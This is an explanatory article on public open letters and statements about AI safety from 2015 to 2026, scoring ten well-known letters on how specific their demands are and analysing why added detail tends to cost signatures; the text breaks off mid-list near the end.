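# Open letters and public calls on AI safety: why they often name no specific measures, and what they are for

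## What is an open letter on AI safety, and what would make one concrete?

An open letter is a public text addressed to decision-makers, named or unnamed, and signed by people who did not all write it. Open letters on AI safety are about the serious harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do through misuse, accident or a loss of human control, and what governments and companies should do to prevent it. Researchers, company executives, Nobel laureates and former heads of government have signed many of them since 2015. Some fill several pages, but the best known, from May 2023, is one sentence long. Organisers tend to call the shorter ones "statements" or "calls", but they work the same way. A common complaint about all of them is that the signatories say something must be done without saying what.

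### Who drafts a letter and who signs it

The organisers of an open letter are the people or bodies that draft the text, recruit the first signatories and publish it. A signatory is any person or organisation whose name appears under the text, including the many who did not help write it.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it, so most signatories could only accept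 the text as it stood or decline to sign. The institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

Organisers recruit the first signatories in private so that the list is already impressive on the day of release. When the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Four economists organised a statement on AI and the economy in July 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reported sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories on the first day. But somebody shared the pause letter on social media before its release date, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The organisers of a November 2026 statement now email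 each new signatory for confirmation.

The list of signatories usually stays open after a letter is released. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,171 names at one early count. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists 1,324 by 2 August, five days after publication.

A long list of signatures doesn't measure how widely employees agree with a letter, though. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a count from the first evening that compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of the staff of Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, and Mowshowitz inferred that the recruiting had concentrated on senior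 people. Overall, 4% had signed, and it is largely unclear what the other 96% think, since nobody knows how many of them were invited to sign.

It can also be hard to tell who the organisers are. In November 2026 a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists attacked Anthropic's reputation for safety in the MisAnthropic Statement. That day, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined" the coalition in signing. Six days later the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the center had led it.

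### Petitions, commitments, laws and agendas

An open letter draws its force mostly from who signs it, while a petition depends on how many people sign. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers not to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 names, almost 400 of them from Google. The letter was meant to show that the companies' own staff objected, so an outsider's signature would have added little. A Change.org petition, *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), then took up the employees' cause and invited the general public to sign. Some letters are also petitions. The Future of Life Institute recruited scientists and public figures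 for its 2025 statement on superintelligence, then opened it to everyone and collected 134,015 signatures.

A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own conduct, and employees cannot make one by signing a letter, however senior they are. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed "We Must Act Now", and Silicon Canals, an online magazine, observed that their names added weight to the warning but did not make it a corporate commitment. The employees who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* did so in a personal capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed that statement separately, as companies, but they were endorsing a request to the US government and did not promise to change their own pace of work.

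An open letter binds nobody, although its signatories may ask for a law, which a court or regulator can enforce even against people who disagree with it. A letter also differs from a research or policy agenda, which divides a problem into tasks and states what result would count as progress on each.

### Problem, remedy and motive

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a sociological review of some fifteen years of research on how movements present their causes, distinguishes three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, or at least a plan for addressing the problem. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. In an appeal about AI, "companies are racing to build systems they cannot control" would be diagnostic, "a regulator should license the largest systems" prognostic, and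 "only a few years remain" motivational.

Each task has its own difficulties. Peace groups of the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame the defence industry, runaway technology, capitalism or one of the superpowers. Benford and Snow found that organisations within a movement differ largely in the remedies they propose. American opponents of the death penalty, for example, were divided between those who wanted to abolish it and litigators who tried to save their clients one at a time. Efforts to motivate people can also backfire. The more nuclear disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty instead.

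These findings come from movements with members, rival organisations and years of activity, whereas the signatories of a letter may never meet. It is safest to use the three-part scheme to sort a letter's sentences, because it does not by itself predict how the letter will fare.

The usual complaint about AI letters is that the middle part lacks detail. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘We are driving in the fog’*, called "We Must Act Now" a demand for the means to see clearly and "not a policy platform". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to destroy humanity, went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause. Where the signatories wrote of buying time to "strengthen oversight", he asked how oversight would solve the problem.

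Open letters can also be vague about the problem they describe. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind protested that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that they accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. Some organisers reject the charge of vagueness. The Future of Life Institute described its pause proposal as "specific" because it covered one activity by a very small number of companies.

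### Five questions

Whether a text is specific need not be a matter of taste. A request is concrete to the extent that it answers five questions:

1. Who is to act?
2. What are they to do?
3. At what threshold, or in what amount?
4. By when?
5. How could anyone check that they did it?

A vague call might read "Governments must act on AI." A concrete one might read "From 1 July 2027 the European Commission's AI Office should run the CyberGym test on every new general-purpose AI model before release, forbid the sale in the European Union of any model that completes more than half of the tasks, and publish each score within 30 days." Both examples are invented, but CyberGym is a real test of whether AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

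| Question | "Governments must act on AI" | The AI Office sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Every government, so none in particular | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What? | "Act" | Test each new model before release and forbid the sale of those above the limit |
| Threshold or amount? | None | More than half of the tasks completed |
| By when? | No date | 1 July 2027 |
| How to check? | No way to tell, since a speech or a committee would count | Compare the published scores with the models on sale |

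A government could claim to have satisfied the vague sentence by banning AI research or by publishing a brochure. For the concrete sentence, anyone could check in August 2027 whether the AI Office had complied.

The third question is easy to overlook because a phrase can sound like a threshold without specifying one. When critics of the pause letter asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply above some level of it. Computation is a workable measure, but a regulator would still have needed a specific number. For a request to spend money, the question is how much, and for a ban, it is what exactly the ban covers.

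A text can answer all five questions and still be a bad idea. The cut-off at half the tasks is arbitrary, and a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair them. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported that a group of technology companies argued in August 2026 for making AI widely available for that kind of defence. Those companies would have good reason to oppose the invented rule, while nobody has much reason to oppose "governments must act". A text can also answer all five questions without being ambitious. "The ministry should publish the minutes of its AI committee by Friday" names an actor, an act, a date and an easy check, but publishing the minutes would change very little.

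### Terms and dates

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Creating common knowledge is one of the stated purposes of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that a rule prohibits outright, ideally with a test for when somebody has crossed it.

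The main letters and statements, with running totals of signatures from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* for those that it organised before 2025, are these:

- January 2015: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Future of Life Institute, 11,251 signatures.
- July 2015: letter from AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons, Future of Life Institute, 34,378 signatures.
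- January 2017: *Asilomar AI Principles*, Future of Life Institute, 5,720 signatures.
- 2018: *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, Future of Life Institute, 5,218 signatures.
- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Future of Life Institute, 31,810 signatures.
- 30 May 2023: *Statement on AI Risk*, Center for AI Safety.
- October 2023: *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute.
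- February 2024: letter to world leaders on existential threats, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, 2,672 signatures.
- March 2024: statement on red lines from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).
- June 2024: *A Right to Warn*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- 22 September 2025: Global Call for AI Red Lines, three research and policy centres with 20 partner organisations.
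- 22 October 2025: *Statement on Superintelligence*, Future of Life Institute, 134,015 signatures.
- February 2026: *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI.
- 27 March 2026: The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026).
- 13 July 2026: *We Must Act Now*, more than 200 economists and AI researchers.
- July 2026: Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), on AI and nuclear weapons.
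- 24 July 2026: *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 235 companies and organisations, in defence of AI models that anyone can download.
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies, on tools for deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development.
- August 2026: technology companies' letter on AI and cyber defence.
- 18 November 2026: *The MisAnthropic Statement*, more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

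## How specific have the main AI letters been?

Ten of the best-known texts, published between March 2023 and November 2026, are enough to check whether AI letters fail to say what should be done. On each of the five questions, a text gets a "yes" if people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether somebody had met the request, a "partly" if the wording narrows the answer but leaves the deciding part open, and a "no" if the wording hardly narrows the answer.

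This section judges how specific each letter is only by the text that people signed. Organisers often publish an FAQ, a press release or a policy paper alongside a letter, but signing the letter does not commit anyone to these. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warn that the answers in their FAQ "may not capture every signatory's individual views".

### A six-month pause and a one-sentence warning

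The oldest of the ten letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is also the most specific. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which specifies who should act, what they should do and when. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose one. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a children's book author and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

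The threshold is less specific, since the letter gives no figure for "more powerful". The signatories also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but didn't say who would verify it. Training happens inside a company's data centres, so an outsider would need access or records to know that it had stopped.

The rest of the letter is much less specific. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in criminal trials, where a jury decides whether it has been met. The signatories then listed seven things that governments and developers should build, including new regulators, watermarking, liability for harm and "robust public funding" for safety research, but gave no amounts or dates for any of them.

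Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a far less specific statement, only 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It answers none of the five questions. The subject of the sentence is "mitigating", so it doesn't identify who should act. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes closest to an amount, but it ranks AI among other dangers without specifying how much anyone should spend or give up. Someone who agreed with every word could favour a treaty, a research budget or a race to build safe systems first.

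The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is not much more specific. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, talked of putting guardrails in place and setting up institutions, but did not specify any. But the statement was meant only to "open up discussion", according to its preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

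The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. Meyer (2023) noted that many of the leading players had not signed the pause letter.

### Acting now, and building a better future

Letters from AI optimists can be vague too. On 4 March 2024 the venture capitalist Ron Conway and his firm SV Angel released the letter *Build AI for a Better Future*, which urged everyone to "build, broadly deploy, and use AI to improve people's lives". More than 300 technology vendors signed it, according to TechTarget. The list grew to 701 names, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as investors, start-ups and the musician will.i.am.

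Most of these signatories were already building, deploying or using AI, so they could comply without changing anything. The letter mentions risk and describes mitigating it as everyone's "collective responsibility". Many companies described their products beside their names, including one that makes an AI website builder. VentureBeat reasonably found the letter "short on specificity and context".

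"We Must Act Now", the economists' statement of July 2026, is a little more specific. In the last of its three numbered points, reprinted by Forbes (2026), the signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now", understand the economics of transformative AI, and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. The signatories include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

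The request names three professions but no particular body, and it describes the guardrails only as "needed". The word "now" is less definite here than "immediately" is in the pause letter. A lab can stop a training run in a day, and anyone with access could check the next morning. Understanding an economy takes longer, and a government could claim to have started by setting up one working group.

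### A list without a date and a date without a list

Two texts about red lines each lack something the other has. The first came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the computer scientists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, along with governance experts from Beijing and Toronto. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also lists Russell as a signatory.

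IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- "unduly" increase its own power and influence
- "substantially" help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses" or equivalent harm
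- "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

This list is concrete enough for a regulator to start from, but somebody would still have to set a threshold for each of the terms in quotation marks. The scientists knew this, and they called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was much risk of an AI system crossing one. They also wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but they did not give the figures.

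They did supply one number, asking AI developers and government funders to spend "at least one third of their AI R&D budget" on safety. An earlier statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, had already asked leading developers for the same share. Spending is hard to check against this target, because a company would have to open its accounts and everyone would have to agree on what counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety research and ordinary product work, and a company that counted all of it might claim to be near the target already.

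The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The deadline makes it possible to check whether such an agreement was reached in time. The call had more than 200 signatories at its launch on 22 September 2025, according to Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* (2025). The list has since grown to over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

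The organisers' FAQ gives ten examples of what the agreement could prohibit, from AI systems with the authority to launch nuclear weapons to systems that nobody can switch off. But the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and the organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The FAQ also softens the deadline. Under "next steps", the organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 the United Nations General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce the start of negotiations. A government that only opened talks in December would fit that plan without doing what the signatories asked for.

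### A ban that nobody is to impose, and tools that nobody has to use

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. A prohibition is a specific measure, but the statement does not say who should impose it or when it should start.

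The Statement on Superintelligence defines what it would ban by how far a system outperforms humans. That definition is enough to recognise a finished system, but a ban on development has to take effect earlier, and somebody would have to decide which training runs were likely to lead to superintelligence. The two conditions for lifting the ban also need someone to interpret them. It is unclear whether 60% support in a poll would count as strong public buy-in, or which scientists would have to agree.

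More than 800 public figures had signed the statement when the institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. After signing opened to the public, the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures at one count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

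*Pacing the Frontier* has almost the opposite gap. It is the only one of the ten to address a single national government. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The government could fulfill the whole request by helping to develop those tools, even if it never used them.

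The letter does not describe the tools, and "support" might mean anything from a billion dollars to a friendly speech. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected comments from signatories, who had different things in mind. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that the labs would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

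### Promises about a company's own conduct

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked for something smaller and described it much better. The letter appeared on 4 June 2024, endorsed by Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Six of its thirteen signatories stayed anonymous. Of the five who still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name.

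"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on "advanced AI companies" to commit to four principles. A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned. It should set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It should support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets. It should also not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

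The first principle could go into a contract almost as written, and an employee who has the contract could check whether the company complied. The third is the least specific, because almost any company would say it has an open culture. The fourth depends on whether an "adequate" internal process exists, which a company and a whistleblower would probably dispute. The signatories set no deadline for any of the four.

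The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is an open letter only in a loose sense, because the governments and companies that signed it are also the ones who are supposed to act. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a "common responsibility" for building safe AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

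The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". These are recognisable acts, but the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company excuse any test it skips. President Macron's summary was firmer. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said that participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models.

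### The ten texts side by side

The table gives two points for each "yes" and one for each "partly", so a text that answered all five questions would score 10.

| Letter | Signatories | Who? | What? | Threshold or amount? | By when? | How to check? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 31,810 experts and members of the public | Yes: AI labs, failing that governments | Yes: stop training | Partly: six months, but "more powerful" is undefined | Yes: immediately | Partly: "verifiable", no method | 8 |
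| Beijing statement on red lines | Scientists at one meeting | Yes: developers, funders, regulators | Yes: five bans, registration, spending | Partly: one third of R&D, other figures missing | Partly: registration immediately | Partly: audits, but no tests yet | 7 |
| A Right to Warn | 13 current and former AI company staff | Yes: advanced AI companies | Yes: four principles | Partly: "adequate" is undefined | No | Partly: contracts are checkable | 6 |
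| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 300+ prominent people, 90+ organisations | Partly: governments in general | Partly: agree on red lines, none listed | No | Yes: end of 2026 | Partly: an agreement would be public | 5 |
| Paris Call | 6 countries, 10 companies | Yes: the signatories | Yes: testing, alerts, shutdown mechanisms | No | No | Partly: outsiders test some models | 5 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015, from laureates to the public | No | Yes: prohibit development | Partly: defined only for a finished system | No | No | 3 |
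| Pacing the Frontier | 1,324 AI company employees | Yes: the US government | Partly: support work on unnamed tools | No | No | No | 3 |
| We Must Act Now | 200+ economists, AI researchers and executives | Partly: three professions | Partly: study the economy, build institutions | No | No: only "now" | No | 2 |
| Build AI for a Better Future | 701, mostly companies and investors | No: "everyone" | Partly: build, deploy and use AI | No | No | No | 1 |
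| Statement on AI Risk | 350+ executives and academics | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Five of the ten texts name a recognisable act, and five name an actor that a reader could identify. The complaint that AI letters never say what to do is therefore wrong for half of these texts. Vagueness is still the norm, since only 12 of the fifty answers are a clear "yes", while 16 are partial and 22 are missing.

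The letters are least specific on the later questions in the list. None of the ten includes a complete threshold or a complete way to check compliance, and only two include a clear date. Critics of a letter would often do better to ask what threshold it sets and how compliance would be checked than to ask what it calls for.

### Are smaller or more similar groups more specific?

Smaller groups seem to write more specific texts. The three smallest are the thirteen people behind A Right to Warn, the sixteen governments and companies in Paris, and the scientists in Beijing, who all attended a single meeting. Their texts average 6 points, compared with about 3 for the other seven.

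But the pause letter has the highest score and the second-largest number of signatures. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. Here it would be −1 if every longer list of names came with a vaguer text, and 0 if there were no tendency either way. Across all ten texts it is about −0.2, which is close to no tendency. Without the pause letter it is about −0.6, which would be a fairly strong tendency. Because the pattern depends so heavily on one letter, it is weak evidence that texts with more signatures are vaguer.

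Signature totals are a poor measure of how many people the organisers had to satisfy, since most signatories sign a text that is already finished. A better measure is how many people had to agree to the text before publication, but organisers seldom disclose this.

Similarity among the signatories explains even less. Everyone who signed *A Right to Warn* had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and 1,116 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at four companies. Yet *A Right to Warn* scores 6 and *Pacing the Frontier* scores 3. The companies behind *Build AI for a Better Future* had a common interest in selling AI, but their text is one of the least specific of the ten. The subject may matter more than the people, because employees know what is in their own contracts and can say which clause they want removed, whereas nobody has yet built the tools for pacing a whole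 industry.

Length probably also affects how specific a letter is. A 22-word statement has little room for a threshold, while the Beijing statement fills a couple of pages. But SV Angel's letter scores lower than the superintelligence statement despite being much longer.

These results rest on ten texts chosen because they are well known, and a different selection could easily change them. In October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked for what the institute called "three concrete US policies". Adding it would presumably raise the average, and counting the research priorities that came with the 2015 letter might do the same. The scoring is also a matter of judgement, and a more generous marker might accept "governments" as an actor or one third of a budget as a complete answer.

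The ten texts are also not independent of each other. Bengio and Russell signed or endorsed at least six of them, including those with the highest and lowest scores. They evidently do not insist on a particular level of detail, since they supported both a six-month pause and a single sentence that does not specify who should act. A better way to study the effect of detail would be to compare successive drafts of one letter, with the same organisers and subject, and see who dropped out as the wording changed.

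## Why does each added detail cost signatures?

Anyone who signs an open letter endorses all of it, so one sentence they can't accept is reason enough to refuse. Each detail an organiser adds gives people another possible reason to object. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI* that when organisers bring many people together, strong disagreements about what each is comfortable signing lead to "vague language". On this view, which might be called the coalition explanation, organisers knowingly leave out details to keep people who would disagree about them.

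### How fast does support fall?

Suppose each clause of a draft is acceptable to a share p of the people an organiser asks, and that views on the clauses are independent, so someone who dislikes one clause is no more likely than anyone else to dislike another. The share who accept all k clauses is then p^k. If p is 0.9, 90% of people accept a text with one clause, 73% accept one with three, 35% accept one with ten, and 4% accept one with thirty.

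In practice, some clauses are more divisive than others. One that only half of people accept loses as many signatures as six or seven that 90% accept. Making an existing clause more specific can also lose as many signatures as adding a new one. Nearly everyone might sign "companies should spend more on safety", but if the organiser changes "more" to "a third of their research budget", some people will find a third too much and others too little.

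Views on AI policy are not independent, though. Someone who distrusts regulators will probably object to several clauses about regulation, and someone who trusts them may accept them all. Suppose 80% of people accept each clause with probability 0.98 and the other 20% with probability 0.58. The average is still 0.9, but now about 44% accept all thirty clauses, roughly ten times as many as before. Almost all of them belong to the larger group. If the organiser had asked only that group, about 55% would have accepted the whole text, so a letter for a like-minded group can include much more detail than one for a mixed group.

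Many people also sign texts they only partly accept. If everyone were willing to overlook one objection, 74% would sign the ten-clause text even if each person's views on the different clauses were independent.

| Clauses | Independent views | Views that cluster in two groups | Independent views, one objection overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 74% |
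| 30 | 4% | 44% | 18% |

These figures are illustrations, and the real value of p for any AI letter is unknown. It would be hard to estimate from the signatures, because people also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to the text. Mitchell, for example, told Fast Company that she had not signed some letters she agreed with, partly out of fatigue.

The formula gives the share of people who would sign, so the number of signatures also depends on how many people are asked. If 4.2% of people accept a thirty-clause text, an organiser who reaches a million members of the public can collect about 42,000 names, while one who asks 350 prominent experts will get about 15. This may be how the pause letter combined so much detail with so many signatures. It was open to the public, but Roose noted that few people at the leading AI labs had signed it.

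### The menu of thirty interventions

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement did attract the heads of those labs. Dan Hendrycks told Roose in May 2023 that the organisers had not wanted to push a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". They kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or remedies. Another reason Hendrycks gave was that "people might object to small details", as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

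Thirty proposals could obscure a warning even if every signatory supported them all, because readers would not know which to remember. This dilution is a separate problem from objections, and only the worry about objections supports the coalition explanation. The Columbia Journalism Review said the statement was brief because its signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

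Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", yet he signed a sentence with no technical content. A week earlier, according to Roose, he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he had also supported government licences for the most advanced models. The short statement allowed him to sign alongside people who might have rejected both ideas.

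Meyer, less generously, thought the lack of detail appealed to AI executives because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do later. Altman's signature is consistent with either interpretation. To tell them apart, an organiser would need to add a detail that researchers dispute but that would not burden the companies. If executives refuse only what limits them, they should still sign, and most of those who decline should be researchers.

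### "Extinction" and the missing red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on prohibitions but names none. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its organisers, wrote in an online discussion with critics that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project".

Segerie wrote that they also deliberately did not centre the call on the word "extinction", because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, which advisers and early signatories had told them policymakers and the public would find more concrete. Reaching a final text took far longer than they expected. Some of the team had thought they could finish the project in ten days, and even Segerie's more cautious estimate was too low by about a factor of ten.

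"Extinction" had been the central word of the Center for AI Safety's statement two years earlier. But most of its first signatories were AI researchers, engineers and executives, whereas the red lines campaign needed politicians. The share of people who will accept a clause depends on whom the organiser asks, so a word that was acceptable in one letter may put off too many potential signatories of another.

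Segerie's account is good evidence that the organisers expected to lose signatures by adding detail, but it doesn't show how many they would have lost. They never published a version with red lines, and he was defending the call against people who thought it was empty. He also gave a reason for leaving the red lines out that didn't depend on signatures. The core team was unsure how to word them, and he thought some proposed wordings would do more harm than good.

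The Future of Life Institute apparently made a similar choice a month later. TIME reported that the Statement on Superintelligence "was kept minimal" to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, told the magazine that meaningful change would require regulation, but the signatories didn't have to endorse any particular regulation.

### The clause that won one economist and lost another

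Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a Nobel laureate, signed "We Must Act Now" only after helping to revise it. He wrote that he "did not feel like I could sign the initial version". He did not say which words he had changed, but he singled out the ending, where the signatories call for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". He had been arguing for this for more than a decade.

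The same ending lost the organisers a signature they might have expected. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the four organisers, had worked with Andrew McAfee on the economics of technology for 15 years and asked him to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) went through the text sentence by sentence. He accepted the first paragraph and would have used a stronger verb than "may". He disliked that the letter listed the risks before the benefits. He strongly agreed that economists must understand AI, but he could not accept "steer", which he read as a call to govern the technology before anyone knows what its effects will be.

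McAfee then published his own version. He kept the three-paragraph structure, but in the last sentence he called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever problems AI brings. One reader replied that they preferred the original because Congress had been too slow to deal with social media's harm to children and would be too slow again. So McAfee's wording would have gained one signature but might have lost others.

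Neither ending is specific, since "steer" and "respond" both leave open which institution should do what. McAfee and Acemoglu disagreed about the general direction of policy, so an organiser could not have satisfied both by cutting a number or a date. The only vaguer option was to drop the steering clause and call for better understanding alone.

Even with that clause, people who seldom agree signed the statement. Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) listed Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and reported that the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures two days after publication. Its reporters judged that the organisers had achieved this by keeping the statement "tight and vague". Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* similarly observed that most statements that 200 people are willing to sign can seem "fairly anodyne".

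Acemoglu's experience also shows that some signatories have more influence over a text than others. A Nobel laureate could ask for changes before publication, while the hundreds of people who signed in the following days signed the published version. An organiser therefore needs to satisfy a few people whose names will attract the others, so the final wording may reflect their views more than the average signatory's.

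### Asking for brakes without asking anyone to brake

*Pacing the Frontier* had to be acceptable to employees of rival companies and, if possible, to the companies themselves. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the text's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but he did not say which words the company had changed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who did not help draft the letter, thought it lay on the "Pareto frontier" of what a letter can say and who will sign it. That would mean the organisers could not have said anything stronger without losing signatories, or gained signatories without saying less.

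Mowshowitz pointed to several choices that kept people willing to sign. The signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, so people who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign. They wrote "pacing", which is milder than "pause" or "shutdown". They also left out the full extent of the danger. When Nate Soares proposed a clause about the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", Mowshowitz preferred it to the original but thought the word "stop" would have put off a lot of signatories.

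Nobody outside the drafting can check that judgement directly, but the signatories' own comments support it. Those published with *Pacing the Frontier* conflict on several points that a longer letter would have had to settle:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet.
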